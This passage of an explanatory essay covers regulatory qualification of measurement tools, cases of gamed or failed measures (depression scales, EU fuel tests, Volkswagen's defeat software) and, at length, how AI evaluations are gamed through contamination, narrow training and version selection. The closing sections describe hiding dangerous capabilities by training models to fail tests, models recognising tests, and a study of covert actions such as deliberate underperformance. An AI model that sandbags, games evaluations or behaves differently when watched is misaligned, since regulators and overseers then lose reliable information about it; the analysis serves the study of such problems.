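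The FDA aims to review a letter of intent within 3 months, a plan within 6 and a full evidence package within 10. If the agency takes the full time allowed and meets every target, review on each route takes at least the sum of the targets that apply.

| Who wants what | Starting point | Sum of FDA review targets |
|---|---|---|
| Original applicant changes the tool | Evidence plan | 6 + 10 = 16 months |
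| Original applicant changes the context of use | Letter of intent | 3 + 6 + 10 = 19 months |
| Anyone else changes the tool or the context of use | Letter of intent | 3 + 6 + 10 = 19 months |
| FDA rescinds or modifies on its own initiative | None | No target |

These totals exclude the time the applicant needs to gather evidence and the time the FDA takes for its initial check that each submission is complete. The review period starts only when the agency declares the submission reviewable, and the agency sets no deadline for the initial check. The guidance doesn't bind the FDA, so an applicant has no remedy when a review runs late.

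Reviews usually run late. In *Hurry Up and Wait*, Collins, Allen and three colleagues (2025) examined 61 biomarker projects that the FDA had accepted into its programme by July 2025. All five researchers work for Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy organisation that wants the programme to move faster. Its summary of the study, *Data-Driven Insights*, gives a median review time of 14 months for evidence plans. For letters of intent, the median was 6 months overall, but 13.4 months for projects accepted since the 2020 guidance, which was supposed to make reviews more predictable.

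The same source lists no typical time for reviewing a full package, but the GLDH letter includes one example. The FDA received that package on 2 December 2023 and reached its decision on 12 November 2025, a little over 23 months later. Those months may include the initial check, so the formal review may not have exceeded its 10-month target by the full difference.

Based on these figures, a revision might take roughly 37 months by the shorter route, with about 14 for the plan and 23 for the full package. The longer route would add 13 months for the letter of intent, for a total of 50. Applicants also took a median of 31 months to write an evidence plan after the FDA accepted their letter, which would bring the longer route to nearly seven years. These totals mix medians with a single case, and all the figures come from new tools. A small change to a well-studied tool might go faster because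 much of the evidence would already exist.

It is unclear how much of that evidence an applicant can reuse, particularly when the context of use changes. The FDA advises applicants to be "judicious in scope" when they first propose a context of use, and says in its *Drug Development Tool (DDT) qualification process* that they can submit more data later to widen it. On its programme page, though, it describes widening as a new project. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) says that applicants may have to repeat much of the process, and that they get little guidance on how to begin. The organisation wrote the paper with a working group that included staff from Amgen, Genentech, Biogen and AstraZeneca, which would benefit from easier qualification, but the criticism fits the FDA's description of the route.

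The group also points out that a laboratory method can change while the biomarker stays the same. For example, researchers might switch from an older chemical test to sequencing to detect a gene. They would need to show that sequencing finds the gene reliably, but the evidence linking the gene to the disease would still hold. The group wants the FDA to treat a change of method separately from a change in the context of use, and to let applicants agree on future changes with the agency in advance. The FDA already allows such advance agreement for some medical devices through predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the modifications it expects to make and how it will test them.

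Such reforms would help keep good tools current but would do less to remove tools that should be withdrawn. The group's recommendations concentrate on qualifying biomarkers faster and using them more widely. This focus is understandable, since a company that has built a trial around a qualified biomarker gains nothing if the FDA withdraws it.

Even a successful revision may leave the old version in place. When the FDA accepts a change proposed by an outsider, it can merge the two versions, or it can keep the original qualified and qualify the new version as well. Keeping both protects companies in the middle of a trial, but it also means that no company has to switch. A company whose earlier results all use the old version has much the same reason to stay with it as antidepressant makers had to stay with the Hamilton scale.

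### Has the FDA ever rescinded a qualification?

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public report of the FDA rescinding a drug development tool's qualification or modifying one on its own initiative. The law requires the agency to publish any such decision and to update its public information at least twice a year. The FDA intends to keep the letters on its website, where *Status of Biomarker Qualification Submissions* directs readers to a searchable database of projects, including those from before the 2016 law.

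The FDA's summary figures don't show whether any tool has had its qualification rescinded. In its update of 2 February, the FDA (2026) counted 20 qualified tools as of 1 January, four of them new in the previous 12 months. A trade report, *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Deo, 2026), put the total at 22 by 31 July. The FDA's tables have no row for rescissions, and their count of tools qualified "to date" might not fall if one lost its status. The FDA's *21st Century Cures Act Report Regarding the Qualification Process under Section 507*, which covers the programme's first five years, lists 118 letters of intent, seven full packages and six qualified tools. It doesn't cover rescissions because Congress, which requested the report and specified its contents, didn't ask for them.

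The FDA usually calls a project "withdrawn" when the applicant has abandoned it before qualification, or has made no progress and stopped answering the agency. Friends of Cancer Research counted four biomarker projects that were "withdrawn or rescinded before reaching qualification", so these were not cases of the FDA revoking a qualification. The FDA also lists a bowel disease questionnaire for children and teenagers as "Withdrawn" in *Clinical Outcome Assessments (COA) Qualification Program Submissions*, a table of projects that were still awaiting a final decision. Its developers could bring it back by sending a new letter of intent.

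A tool's absence from an FDA list is weak evidence that the tool was withdrawn. The agency's web page listed seven qualified outcome assessments in March 2026, although the agency's summary figures gave eight for the start of January. Most likely, nobody had updated the page. The FDA's page on the qualification process is also out of date, since it still describes the 2020 guidance as a draft.

If the FDA has never rescinded a qualification, this is partly because it has granted so few. Suppose, in round numbers, that 20 tools had each been qualified for an average of five years, for a total of 100 years. If each tool independently had a 3% chance of losing its status in any given year, the chance of no rescissions would be 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%. A record of zero would be good evidence against rates much above 3% a year, but it couldn't rule out 1% or 2%. Even at 2%, about 18% of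 tools would lose their status within ten years.

The FDA may also have had little reason to act. It had qualified only eight of the 61 biomarker projects that Collins and colleagues examined, and tools that pass such a slow and selective process may be sound. The stakes have been low too, at least for the outcome assessments that the FDA qualified only for exploratory use. If one of those turned out to be mediocre, companies could ignore it, and the agency would gain little by formally rescinding it.

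Another possible explanation is that some tools have deteriorated and nobody has checked. New information about a tool comes mainly from people who use it, so a rarely used tool can keep its status unexamined. A heavily used tool would produce plenty of information, but rescinding its qualification would upset more people. Telling these explanations apart would require finding a qualified tool that later research had clearly undermined and seeing how long the FDA took to respond. The public record seems to contain no such case, so it doesn't show whether the FDA would withdraw an outdated tool promptly.

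### Device tools and European opinions

The rules for medical devices are looser. The FDA's device centre runs its programme outside section 357, so that section's grounds for rescission, right to a meeting and duty to publish don't apply to device tools. Because the programme rests on guidance, which the FDA first issued in 2017 and updated in 2023, it is easier to change. The agency wouldn't need to ask Congress before starting to review every device tool after five years, but it could drop the reviews just as easily. The owner of a device tool also has fewer guarantees if the FDA changes its mind.

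Withdrawing a device tool could also do more damage. Friends of Cancer Research praises the device programme for stating plainly what role a tool may play, such as a primary or secondary endpoint. If the FDA took back such a statement halfway through a trial, a company that had relied on it for its main result would have a serious problem.

The European Medicines Agency's qualification opinions grew out of its power to give companies scientific advice. Its committee for human medicines assesses the evidence, publishes a draft for comment and adopts an opinion. Scientific advice doesn't legally bind the agency or the company, and the procedure has no direct equivalent of the American paragraph on rescinding a qualification. The committee can depart from an earlier view when the science changes. It can also adopt a further opinion on the same measure, as it did when it widened the qualification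 of SV95C from a secondary to a primary endpoint.

That widening happened because the measure's developer came back with more data. Developers have an obvious interest in asking for a wider use but none in reporting that their measure has become obsolete, so in both the United States and Europe the regulator or a competitor would usually have to raise the matter.

### How Europe removed the rabbit pyrogen test

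European authorities have removed an official test from another part of drug regulation. Pyrogens are contaminants that cause fever, and they are dangerous in injected medicines. For decades, manufacturers checked for them by injecting a sample of the product into rabbits and watching for a rise in temperature. The European Pharmacopoeia, which sets legally binding quality standards for medicines, had a chapter describing the test and required it in its entries for many products. This requirement bound companies much more strongly than a qualified tool does.

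The alternative, the monocyte activation test, needs no live animals. Laboratory staff mix the product with human white blood cells and measure the signalling proteins the cells release when exposed to a pyrogen. These proteins trigger fever in people, so measuring them is arguably closer to what doctors care about than measuring a rabbit's temperature. An older laboratory test using horseshoe crab blood had already replaced rabbits for many products, but it detects pyrogens from only one broad group of bacteria, while the monocyte test also detects others.

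The European Pharmacopoeia Commission adopted a chapter on the monocyte test in 2009, and it took effect in 2010. The rabbit test also remained official for years afterwards. A manufacturer could keep using the rabbit test, but to switch, it had to show that the new test worked for its particular product and then get regulators to approve the change. The Commission revised the chapter in 2017 to encourage switching, but many product entries still called for the rabbit test.

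In June 2021 the Commission announced that it would phase out the rabbit test within about five years. Three years later it adopted new versions of 57 texts without the requirement, and these took effect on 1 July 2025. The chapter describing the rabbit test was due to be removed at the start of 2026. Europe took about 15 years to drop the old requirement after accepting the alternative.

The rabbit test was an unusually good candidate for removal. Its replacement spared animals, and a 2010 European directive requires governments to replace animal tests where recognised alternatives exist. No comparable law requires regulators to retire a poor depression scale. A laboratory can also run both pyrogen tests on the same batch and compare the results within days, whereas researchers may have to follow patients for years to learn which of two endpoints better predicts their health.

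For 11 of those 15 years, the Commission offered the new test without setting an end date for the old one, and manufacturers could keep using the old test. The deadline removed that option in Europe, but the United States Pharmacopeia still contained a rabbit test when the European changes took effect, so some companies selling in both markets may have had reason to keep using it.

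## How measures are gamed once approval depends on them

A company can't influence how a rabbit or a dish of blood cells reacts to a contaminated injection. Many other official measures are easier to influence, because scoring them requires judgement or because the company controls part of the set-up. Once approval depends on the result, the company has a reason to use that influence.

### Four ways a score and its target come apart

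Scores can also mislead when nobody is trying to cheat. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If a teacher picks the pupil with the top mark in an exam, that pupil probably has ability but also had some luck on the day. The same pupil would probably score a little lower on another exam.

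In *extremal* failure, a pattern that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in unusual ones. For example, wind gets stronger with height near the ground. An engineer who measured this on low masts and assumed it continued indefinitely would be wrong above the layer of air that the ground slows down.

*Causal* failure happens when acting on a measure changes what made it informative. For example, wind records from an empty hillside predict how much power one windmill there will produce. If a company covers the hillside with windmills, the windmills slow the wind and the old records no longer apply.

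*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with different aims. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill them and collect the money. The number of dead cobras was a reasonable measure of pest control until the authorities started paying for them.

Gaming is the adversarial type of measurement failure. It is worse than noise, which a regulator can estimate and allow for.

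### The arithmetic of noise and of gaming

Suppose that a product's score *M* is its true quality *V* plus an independent error *e*, and that *V* and *e* both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The expected quality of a product that scores *m* is then:

E[*V* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*e*))

If quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5, quality accounts for 1/1.5, or two-thirds, of the variance in scores. A product that scores 3 then has an expected quality of 2, and the other point is, on average, luck. The regulator can correct for this by multiplying every score by two-thirds, or reduce the luck by testing more often. The average of four independent tests has an error variance of only 0.125, so a product with an average score of 3 would have an expected quality of about 2.7.

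Under this formula, a higher score always means higher expected quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) includes the same formula, but its experiments produced a different pattern. The researchers used one automated scorer as a stand-in for human judges and optimised a language model's answers against an imperfect imitation of that scorer. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the true score rose at first and then declined. Noise of this simple kind can't produce a decline, so something else must also have gone wrong.

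El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of pursuing a score depends on how common very large errors are in the score as a measure of the real goal. If they are common enough, the highest scores may mostly reflect those errors, and raising the score further can be useless or even harmful to the goal.

Deliberate effort to raise the score changes the problem again. Suppose a company can choose between two kinds of work. A unit of broad work adds one point to both the score and the quality of the product, while a unit of test-specific work adds three points to the score and nothing to quality. Its product is 30 points short of the pass mark.

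| How the company closes the gap | Units of effort | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad work only | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 12 units of broad work, 6 test-specific | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| Test-specific work only | 10 | 30 | 0 |

All three products get the same score, so the regulator can't tell them apart. Testing four times instead of once doesn't help, because test-specific work raises the score every time. If the regulator validated the test before anything depended on it, companies had no reason to do that work yet, so the data would have shown score and quality rising together point for point.

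If each unit of effort costs $1 million, passing honestly costs $20 million more than gaming the measure. A company would choose to pass honestly only if 30 points of real quality were worth at least that much to it, perhaps because customers would notice the difference. A regulator could also punish gaming, but if it caught only one in ten companies that gamed the measure, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to remove the advantage. Raising the standard would increase the incentive to game, since with a pass mark 60 points away, gaming would save $40 million instead of $20 million.

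### Raised scores at the start of depression trials

Depression trials usually admit only patients who are ill enough. According to *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response*, many published trials require a score of at least 20 on the Hamilton scale. The clinician scoring the patient often knows the cut-off, and the clinic usually earns a fee for each patient it enrols. Several items on the scale require judgement, so a clinician can give a 20 to a patient who should score 18 without feeling dishonest.

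Once the patient is in the trial, the clinician no longer has a reason to inflate the score. If the clinician then accurately rates the patient at 18, the patient appears to have improved by two points, which is about the average advantage of an antidepressant over placebo. This happens in both the drug and placebo groups, so it doesn't automatically favour the drug. But inflating the entry scores makes placebo look more effective and fills the trial with milder cases who have less room to improve, which can hide the effect of a drug that works.

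Kott, zu Eulenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Baseline MADRS Distributions by Inclusionary Scale Use in Major Depression Studies*, looked for this inflation in 7,034 MADRS ratings from the start of 20 trials. The MADRS is the main alternative to the Hamilton scale. In 14 trials, patients needed a minimum MADRS score to enter. The other six set the minimum on the Hamilton scale, so a clinician could not help a patient qualify by raising the MADRS score.

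The average MADRS score was 34.3 in trials that used the scale to decide who got in and 31.0 in the others. After adjusting for how ill each trial required its patients to be, the estimated difference was 2.6 points on a scale that runs from 0 to 60. The researchers think that clinicians raised scores, consciously or not, so that patients would qualify.

Kott and colleagues may be right about inflation, but honest ratings would also have produced some of this difference. A trial that selects patients for high MADRS scores will admit some whose scores were high by chance, which raises the trial's average. Chance variation in MADRS scores has less influence on who enters a trial that selects on the Hamilton scale. The comparison can't separate this effect from inflation. A cluster of scores just above the cut-off would be clearer evidence of inflation, but Kott and colleagues compared only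 averages. Most of them work for Signant Health, which sells services for monitoring the quality of such ratings.

One remedy is to use one scale to admit patients and another to judge the drug. Zu Eulenburg's *Choosing the Appropriate Rating Scale for Patient Inclusion and Primary Endpoint Definition* reports that about a third of trials already do this, but that they have not succeeded more often than the rest. This could be because clinicians can still inflate the entry score and admit patients who are too mildly ill, even if the second scale records their condition accurately. Unpublished trials may also distort the comparison.

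Changing the measure has not ended the problem. Kott and colleagues describe the concern as long-standing and widely acknowledged, yet most trials still use the same scale to select participants and to measure outcomes.

### Europe's fuel consumption test

Data on European cars cover far more cases and a longer period. Until 2017, manufacturers measured a new model's carbon dioxide emissions using the New European Driving Cycle, in which a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds with the car on rollers in a laboratory while instruments measured the exhaust gases. Fuel consumption can be calculated from the result, since almost all the carbon in the fuel becomes carbon dioxide. Many governments based car taxes on these figures, and in 2009 the EU set binding limits on each manufacturer's average emissions, with penalties for exceeding them.

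*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared official emissions figures with data on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Its 15 sources included drivers' fuel logs, company fuel cards and magazine road tests. New cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the official test in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. Most of the researchers work for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that favours stricter rules, but a separate 2017 review, *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, also reported a growing gap of 30% to 40%.

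Between 2001 and 2017, official emissions fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, while an estimate based on German drivers' logs fell only from 182 to 163. The estimated reduction on the road was therefore a little over a third of the official one. The official figures improved by about 1% a year before the binding limits and about 3% a year afterwards.

Manufacturers had several legal ways to do well in the test. The laboratory set the rollers to imitate the resistance a car meets on the road, using figures the manufacturer supplied. Independent organisations measured the same resistance and got higher values. The procedure also allowed tolerances, which manufacturers could use in their favour. Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that the resistance figures explained more than a third of the gap, and another that tolerances and similar flexibilities explained more than half.

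Some of the gap had other causes. Air conditioning and entertainment systems became standard, but laboratories switched them off during the test. Still, the gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, as one would expect if engineers used each redesign to tune the car for the test. A manufacturer that declined to do this had to spend more to meet the same limit.

Europe kept the old test for at least five years after researchers had documented the problem with large samples, and for eight years after the binding limits made the test more important. A Swiss motoring club began comparing road and official figures in 1996 and found almost no difference at first, then a widening one. In its first analysis, published in 2012, the ICCT found a gap of 21% for cars built in 2010. The replacement test, the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure, applied to new models from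 September 2017 and to all new cars a year later.

By then the gap had stopped growing. Manufacturers had met their 2015 target early, so they were under less pressure, and they may also have run out of flexibilities to exploit. A regulator watching only for a widening gap could have concluded in 2017 that the problem was under control.

The gap was much smaller under the new test. In 2018, when cars approved under both tests were on sale in Germany, it was 33% for the old test and 8% for the new one, according to the ICCT. Before the change, the ICCT had expected the new test to have weaknesses of its own, and had called for independent checks on production cars and for emissions tests on the road (ICCT, 2016). The rules partly met these requests. According to the European Commission, they require new cars to carry fuel meters and national authorities to check the official values on cars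 already in use.

The gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions then began to grow again. When the ICCT reported this from drivers' logs, the carmakers' trade association replied that the logs were "not fully representative" and that the official on-board meters had not yet produced enough data to show a trend (Euractiv, *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*). *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) analysed meter readings from about 8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023. For cars other than plug-in hybrids, the gap rose from 18% to 19%, compared with 11% or 12% in the logs for those years.

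A rise of one percentage point over two years is small and doesn't show that manufacturers have learned to game the new test. For plug-in hybrids, though, emissions on the road in 2023 were about five times the official value, mainly because the test overestimated how often people drive these cars on electricity. A manufacturer can benefit from this mistaken assumption without rigging anything, since selling more plug-in hybrids lowers its official average.

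### Volkswagen's test-recognition software

Volkswagen broke the rules outright. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how the company's engineers wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. A laboratory test is easy to recognise because the wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel stays still. The software concerned nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and was unrelated to the gap in fuel consumption.

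Volkswagen began selling diesel cars in the United States in the 2009 model year with software that cheated on emissions tests. The cheating went undetected for about five years, until researchers at West Virginia University reported in 2014 that some Volkswagen diesels emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the limits allowed. It took the US Environmental Protection Agency until 2015, more than a year later, to establish the cause.

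The fuel consumption gap grew mostly through choices that the rules permitted, and anybody with enough drivers' logs could see it. Volkswagen's software, by contrast, made the official results look like those of a clean car, so outsiders could not detect it from those results. A stricter laboratory test might not have helped, because engineers could have programmed the software to detect that test too. The cheating was exposed by measuring the cars in conditions that the software did not detect as a test.

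### A surrogate that failed without gaming

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die. In the 1980s doctors commonly prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, reasonably assuming that this would save lives. The extra beats served as a surrogate endpoint for survival.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption between 1986 and 1989, with more than 1,700 patients at 27 centres. The researchers first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients who had responded to continue the drug or take a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. The drug had therefore already worked for everyone in the comparison, as measured by the surrogate.

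Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased patients' risk of death. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped this part of the trial early.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this was a causal failure. Damaged heart muscle produces extra beats and also makes death more likely, so the beats predicted death in untreated patients. The drugs suppressed the beats without repairing the muscle, and could also cause dangerous rhythms.

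The doctors had counted the beats correctly, and nobody had inflated a score or exploited a loophole. Secret tests, independent scorers and heavy fines would not have helped, because an honest company with perfect recordings would have chosen the same drugs. The researchers found the fault in the measure only by following patients long enough to count deaths.

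## Whether qualified AI evaluations would become training targets

An AI developer can train a model with a particular test in mind. Test questions may get into the training data, by accident or on purpose. The developer may train the model on tasks that resemble the test, or build several versions and release the one that scores best. It may also use the test, or a copy of it, to score the model during training, so that the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a good score. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on the questions themselves but does much less to prevent the other practices.

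### Leaked test items

Contamination can happen when developers first train a language model on internet text, or later during fine-tuning, when they adjust it with smaller sets of chosen examples.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores rise when a model's training text includes the test problems. They trained dozens of small models from scratch, adding between zero and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, to the training text. Up to ten copies made little difference, but about 100 copies raised scores to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell to the level of models that had never seen the test, because the models had memorised solutions without getting better at mathematics.

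The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and leading models have far more. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so a leading model might need fewer than 100. But *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that much of the advantage fades as training continues on fresh text, though a detectable advantage remained for questions inserted 144 times.

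Rewording test questions does not always remove the advantage a model gains from having seen the answers in training. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with a label and four possible answers. The right answer could not be worked out from the task, so a model could know it only by having seen it paired with the label in training. Singh fine-tuned one copy of each model on the answers to half the tasks and another copy on the answers to the other half. Copies that had not seen a task's answer were right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing, and copies that had seen it scored between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points higher. On reworded tasks, the gain was between 3.2 and 10.3 points.

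The two experiments probably produced different results because Singh's reworded tasks kept the same link between label and answer. A model that had memorised the link could still use it, whereas a reworded mathematics problem has no such label. Singh's tasks are also artificial, so we can infer little about real benchmarks from the size of the effect.

Contamination may affect rankings less than people fear. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models' results on four benchmarks with their results on reworded versions of the same questions. If some models had memorised far more than others, the two sets of questions would have ranked them differently. The rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Models deliberately trained on test questions gained about 19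 points more on the original wording than on the reworded one, so the method can detect heavy contamination.

Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises scores by similar amounts across these models. Their data could also mean that the models, which date from 2024 or earlier, had memorised little. But a regulator with a pass mark needs accurate scores as well as an accurate ranking. Suppose four models would score 60, 65, 70 and 75 without contamination, and the pass mark is 80. If contamination adds ten points to each, the ranking stays correct, but two models pass when none should.

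### Training on similar tasks

A developer can raise a model's test score without seeing any of the questions. If it expects multiple-choice questions, for example, it can train the model on thousands of other multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and do not regard it as cheating.

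Their study first appeared in 2024 and its models are now old, but it clearly shows how large the effect can be. They compared 56 models, adjusting for the computing power used to train each one. Models from after November 2023 beat earlier ones by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. After the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, the gap shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks.

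Memorised questions do not easily explain this. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no clear advantage when researchers scored them on the answer to which they gave the highest probability. They pulled ahead when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, apparently because they were better at the format. Differences in preparation may also explain why benchmarks of similar skills often rank different models first, a problem that *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026) addresses.

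This kind of training also raises scores on secret questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, 2026) reports that fine-tuning models on rewritten equivalents of benchmark items raised accuracy on held-back items from the same benchmark by up to 22 points, and by 10 or 11 points when the training data contained a realistic share of equivalents. The gains varied between benchmarks and mostly did not carry over to similar ones. If a regulator published 100 sample questions and kept 400 secret, developers might do better on the secret 400 without much improvement in the wider skill.

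Constantly changing the questions does not fully solve the problem either. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask whatever they like and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025. They also compared a model trained without Arena data with a version fine-tuned on a mixture containing 70% Arena data. The win rate on a closely related test was 23.5% without Arena data and 49.9% with it, but the Arena data brought limited benefits on other tasks. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

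### Choosing versions by score and using the test as a reward

A developer can also raise its score by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Before Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, it tested 27 private versions on Arena. To see how much a developer could gain this way through luck alone, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. A company that could publish only the higher rating would have gained four places without improving its model.

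Luck can also help a model reach a pass mark. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, each of which would get 80% of all possible questions right. On a 500-question test, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If chance affects each version independently, the best of the 27 will score about 83.6% on average, so the developer would probably clear a pass mark of 83% even though every version's true score is 80%. In practice the effect would be smaller, because versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

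Reinforcement learning uses scores more directly. The model attempts many tasks, a scorer grades each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scorer is the official test or a close copy, the model can learn to exploit any flaw in the scoring. In the earlier experiments with an imperfect automated scorer, the true score eventually fell as training continued.

An ordinary test leaves an AI model's parameters unchanged, so the model adapts to the test only if its developer uses the results in training. An article in Issues in Science and Technology overstates the problem when it argues that models adapt to an evaluation while it is happening, with no human involved. Training on the results is a company's decision, so a regulator can make rules about it.

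| Route | What the developer needs | If the items are secret |
|---|---|---|
| Training on leaked items | The items | Closed, unless the items leak |
| Training on similar tasks | A description of the test or some examples | Open |
| Choosing among versions by score | Repeated scores on the test or a good copy | Open |
| Using the test as a reward | A scorer that can grade many attempts | Closed for the real test, open for a copy |

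A regulator may also struggle to keep the test questions secret. Developers usually run their models on their own computers, so a tester has to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues point out that companies that host their own models on Arena can collect every question users ask them. A regulator would have to either run the model on computers that the developer could not monitor or trust the developer not to keep the questions.

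### Why narrow training can be rational

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, set out a mathematical model of what a developer does when it knows how an evaluator will test its product. The evaluator, which could be a regulator, wants AI systems that do well on everything that matters to society. The developer wants a high published score. Each possible task *f* has a weight *μ*(*f*), which states how much the task matters, and *f*(*θ*) is the performance of AI system *θ* on that task. The evaluator wants to maximise:

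*u*(*θ*) = Σ *μ*(*f*) × *f*(*θ*)

Neither the evaluator nor the developer necessarily knows every task. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then trains its system, knowing these rules but not the result of any random draw. Finally, the evaluator runs the test and publishes the score.

Suppose there are five equally important tasks, and the evaluator knows how to test only two. The developer divides its effort among all five. Its system's performance on each task, out of 100, is 100 times the square root of the share of effort spent on that task, so extra effort brings diminishing gains.

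| Where the effort goes | Score on the two tested tasks | Average across all five |
|---|---|---|
| The two tested tasks | 71 | 28 |
| All five tasks equally | 45 | 45 |

If the evaluator announces which two tasks it will test, a developer that wants a high score will train for those two, even though society would be better off with a broader system. The developer only needs to know what kinds of task the test contains, not the questions themselves.

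Truong and colleagues prove that every fixed, published set of tasks carries this risk if it leaves something out. For any such test, there are possible tasks and weights for which the developer's best choice leaves society worse off than it could have been. This is a worst-case result, and the loss may be small or zero if the missing tasks need the same skills as the tested ones.

The evaluator can do better by drawing a task at random and not revealing it in advance. If the developer in the example believes that any of the five tasks might come up, narrow training gives it an expected score of 28 and broad training gives it 45. Broad training is then the better choice, even though the evaluator can test only two tasks, because the developer does not know about this limit.

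The benefit depends on what the developer expects from the test. Truong and colleagues show that society's loss is at most 4*B* × *d*. *B* is the largest possible difference between two systems on any one task, and *d* measures, from 0 to 1, how far the developer's beliefs about the test differ from the tasks' real importance. The loss can never exceed *B*, so this bound is useful only when *d* is below a quarter.

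Repeated testing weakens the guarantee, because each round shows the developer more of what the evaluator tends to ask. If the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters, the limit on the loss after *t* rounds is 4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *N*), where *k* is the number of tasks revealed in each round and *N* is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and ten revealed each round, the guarantee is empty from the 14th round onwards. A regulator that tested one system a month would reach that point in just over a year. Revealing fewer tasks each round would slow this down but make the scores noisier. The regulator could also keep adding tasks that earlier tests had missed, which in this model eventually brings the developer's interests back towards society's.

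The developer in this model cares only about its score and always wants a higher one. A regulated test would probably have a pass mark, which can weaken the incentive to train narrowly. If the pass mark in the five-task example were 60, the developer could reach it on both tested tasks with 72% of its effort. If customers gave it a reason to spread the rest over the other three tasks, its average across all five would be 42, compared with 45 for broad training and 28 for narrow training.

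Leaderboards also make developers compete for position. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model this competition in *Leaderboard Incentives*. In their model, a developer just behind a rival can overtake it with a little more test-specific training, which gives the rival a reason to respond. They prove that under current benchmarks there is generally no point at which every developer would be content to stop. Regulated testing with a pass mark need not produce this race, because one developer can pass without another failing.

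Chen and colleagues recommend that the evaluator give every system the same training on the kind of task being tested before scoring it. In their case study, after 3,000 steps of this training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 further steps to change the ranking. This approach suits tests of capability better than tests of safety behaviour, because training every system to behave well on the test could hide the differences the regulator wants to find.

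### Opposite incentives for safety and danger

Nearly all the evidence on leaderboards and contamination comes from tests on which developers want high scores. They would also want high scores on a safety-behaviour evaluation, but they would want low scores on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which changes the effect of each way of preparing.

Leaked items would usually hurt the developer, because a model that had memorised the answers would look more dangerous than it was. The developer would therefore have good reason to keep them out of its training data. Selecting a version by its score would work as well as before. If 27 versions of a model could each complete 10% of all possible dangerous tasks, the lowest-scoring version would complete only about 7% of a 500-task test on average, again assuming that chance affected each version independently.

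Training for a low score could reduce a model's dangerous abilities or only hide them. A developer might leave detailed material on dangerous viruses out of the training data, so that the model knows less about them. Or it might train the model to fail at tasks that look like the test, which would leave the underlying ability in place. The score could fall by the same amount in both cases. The developer could also get a low score without any special training by giving the model poor software tools or too few attempts when testing it, which a company competing for a high place on a leaderboard has no reason to do.

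Developers cannot push every related score down, though, because they want customers to see that their models are good at chemistry and programming, and these skills overlap with dangerous ones. A model that did very well in ordinary chemistry but very poorly on the official test of dangerous chemistry would look suspicious. But the developer could reply that it had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the regulator would then have to find out how easily users could bypass the refusals.

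### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises signs of a test, such as an artificial-looking scenario, may behave differently as a result, even if nobody at the company intends it.

For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained OpenAI models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They measured how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. On tests unlike those used in training, the rate for the o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

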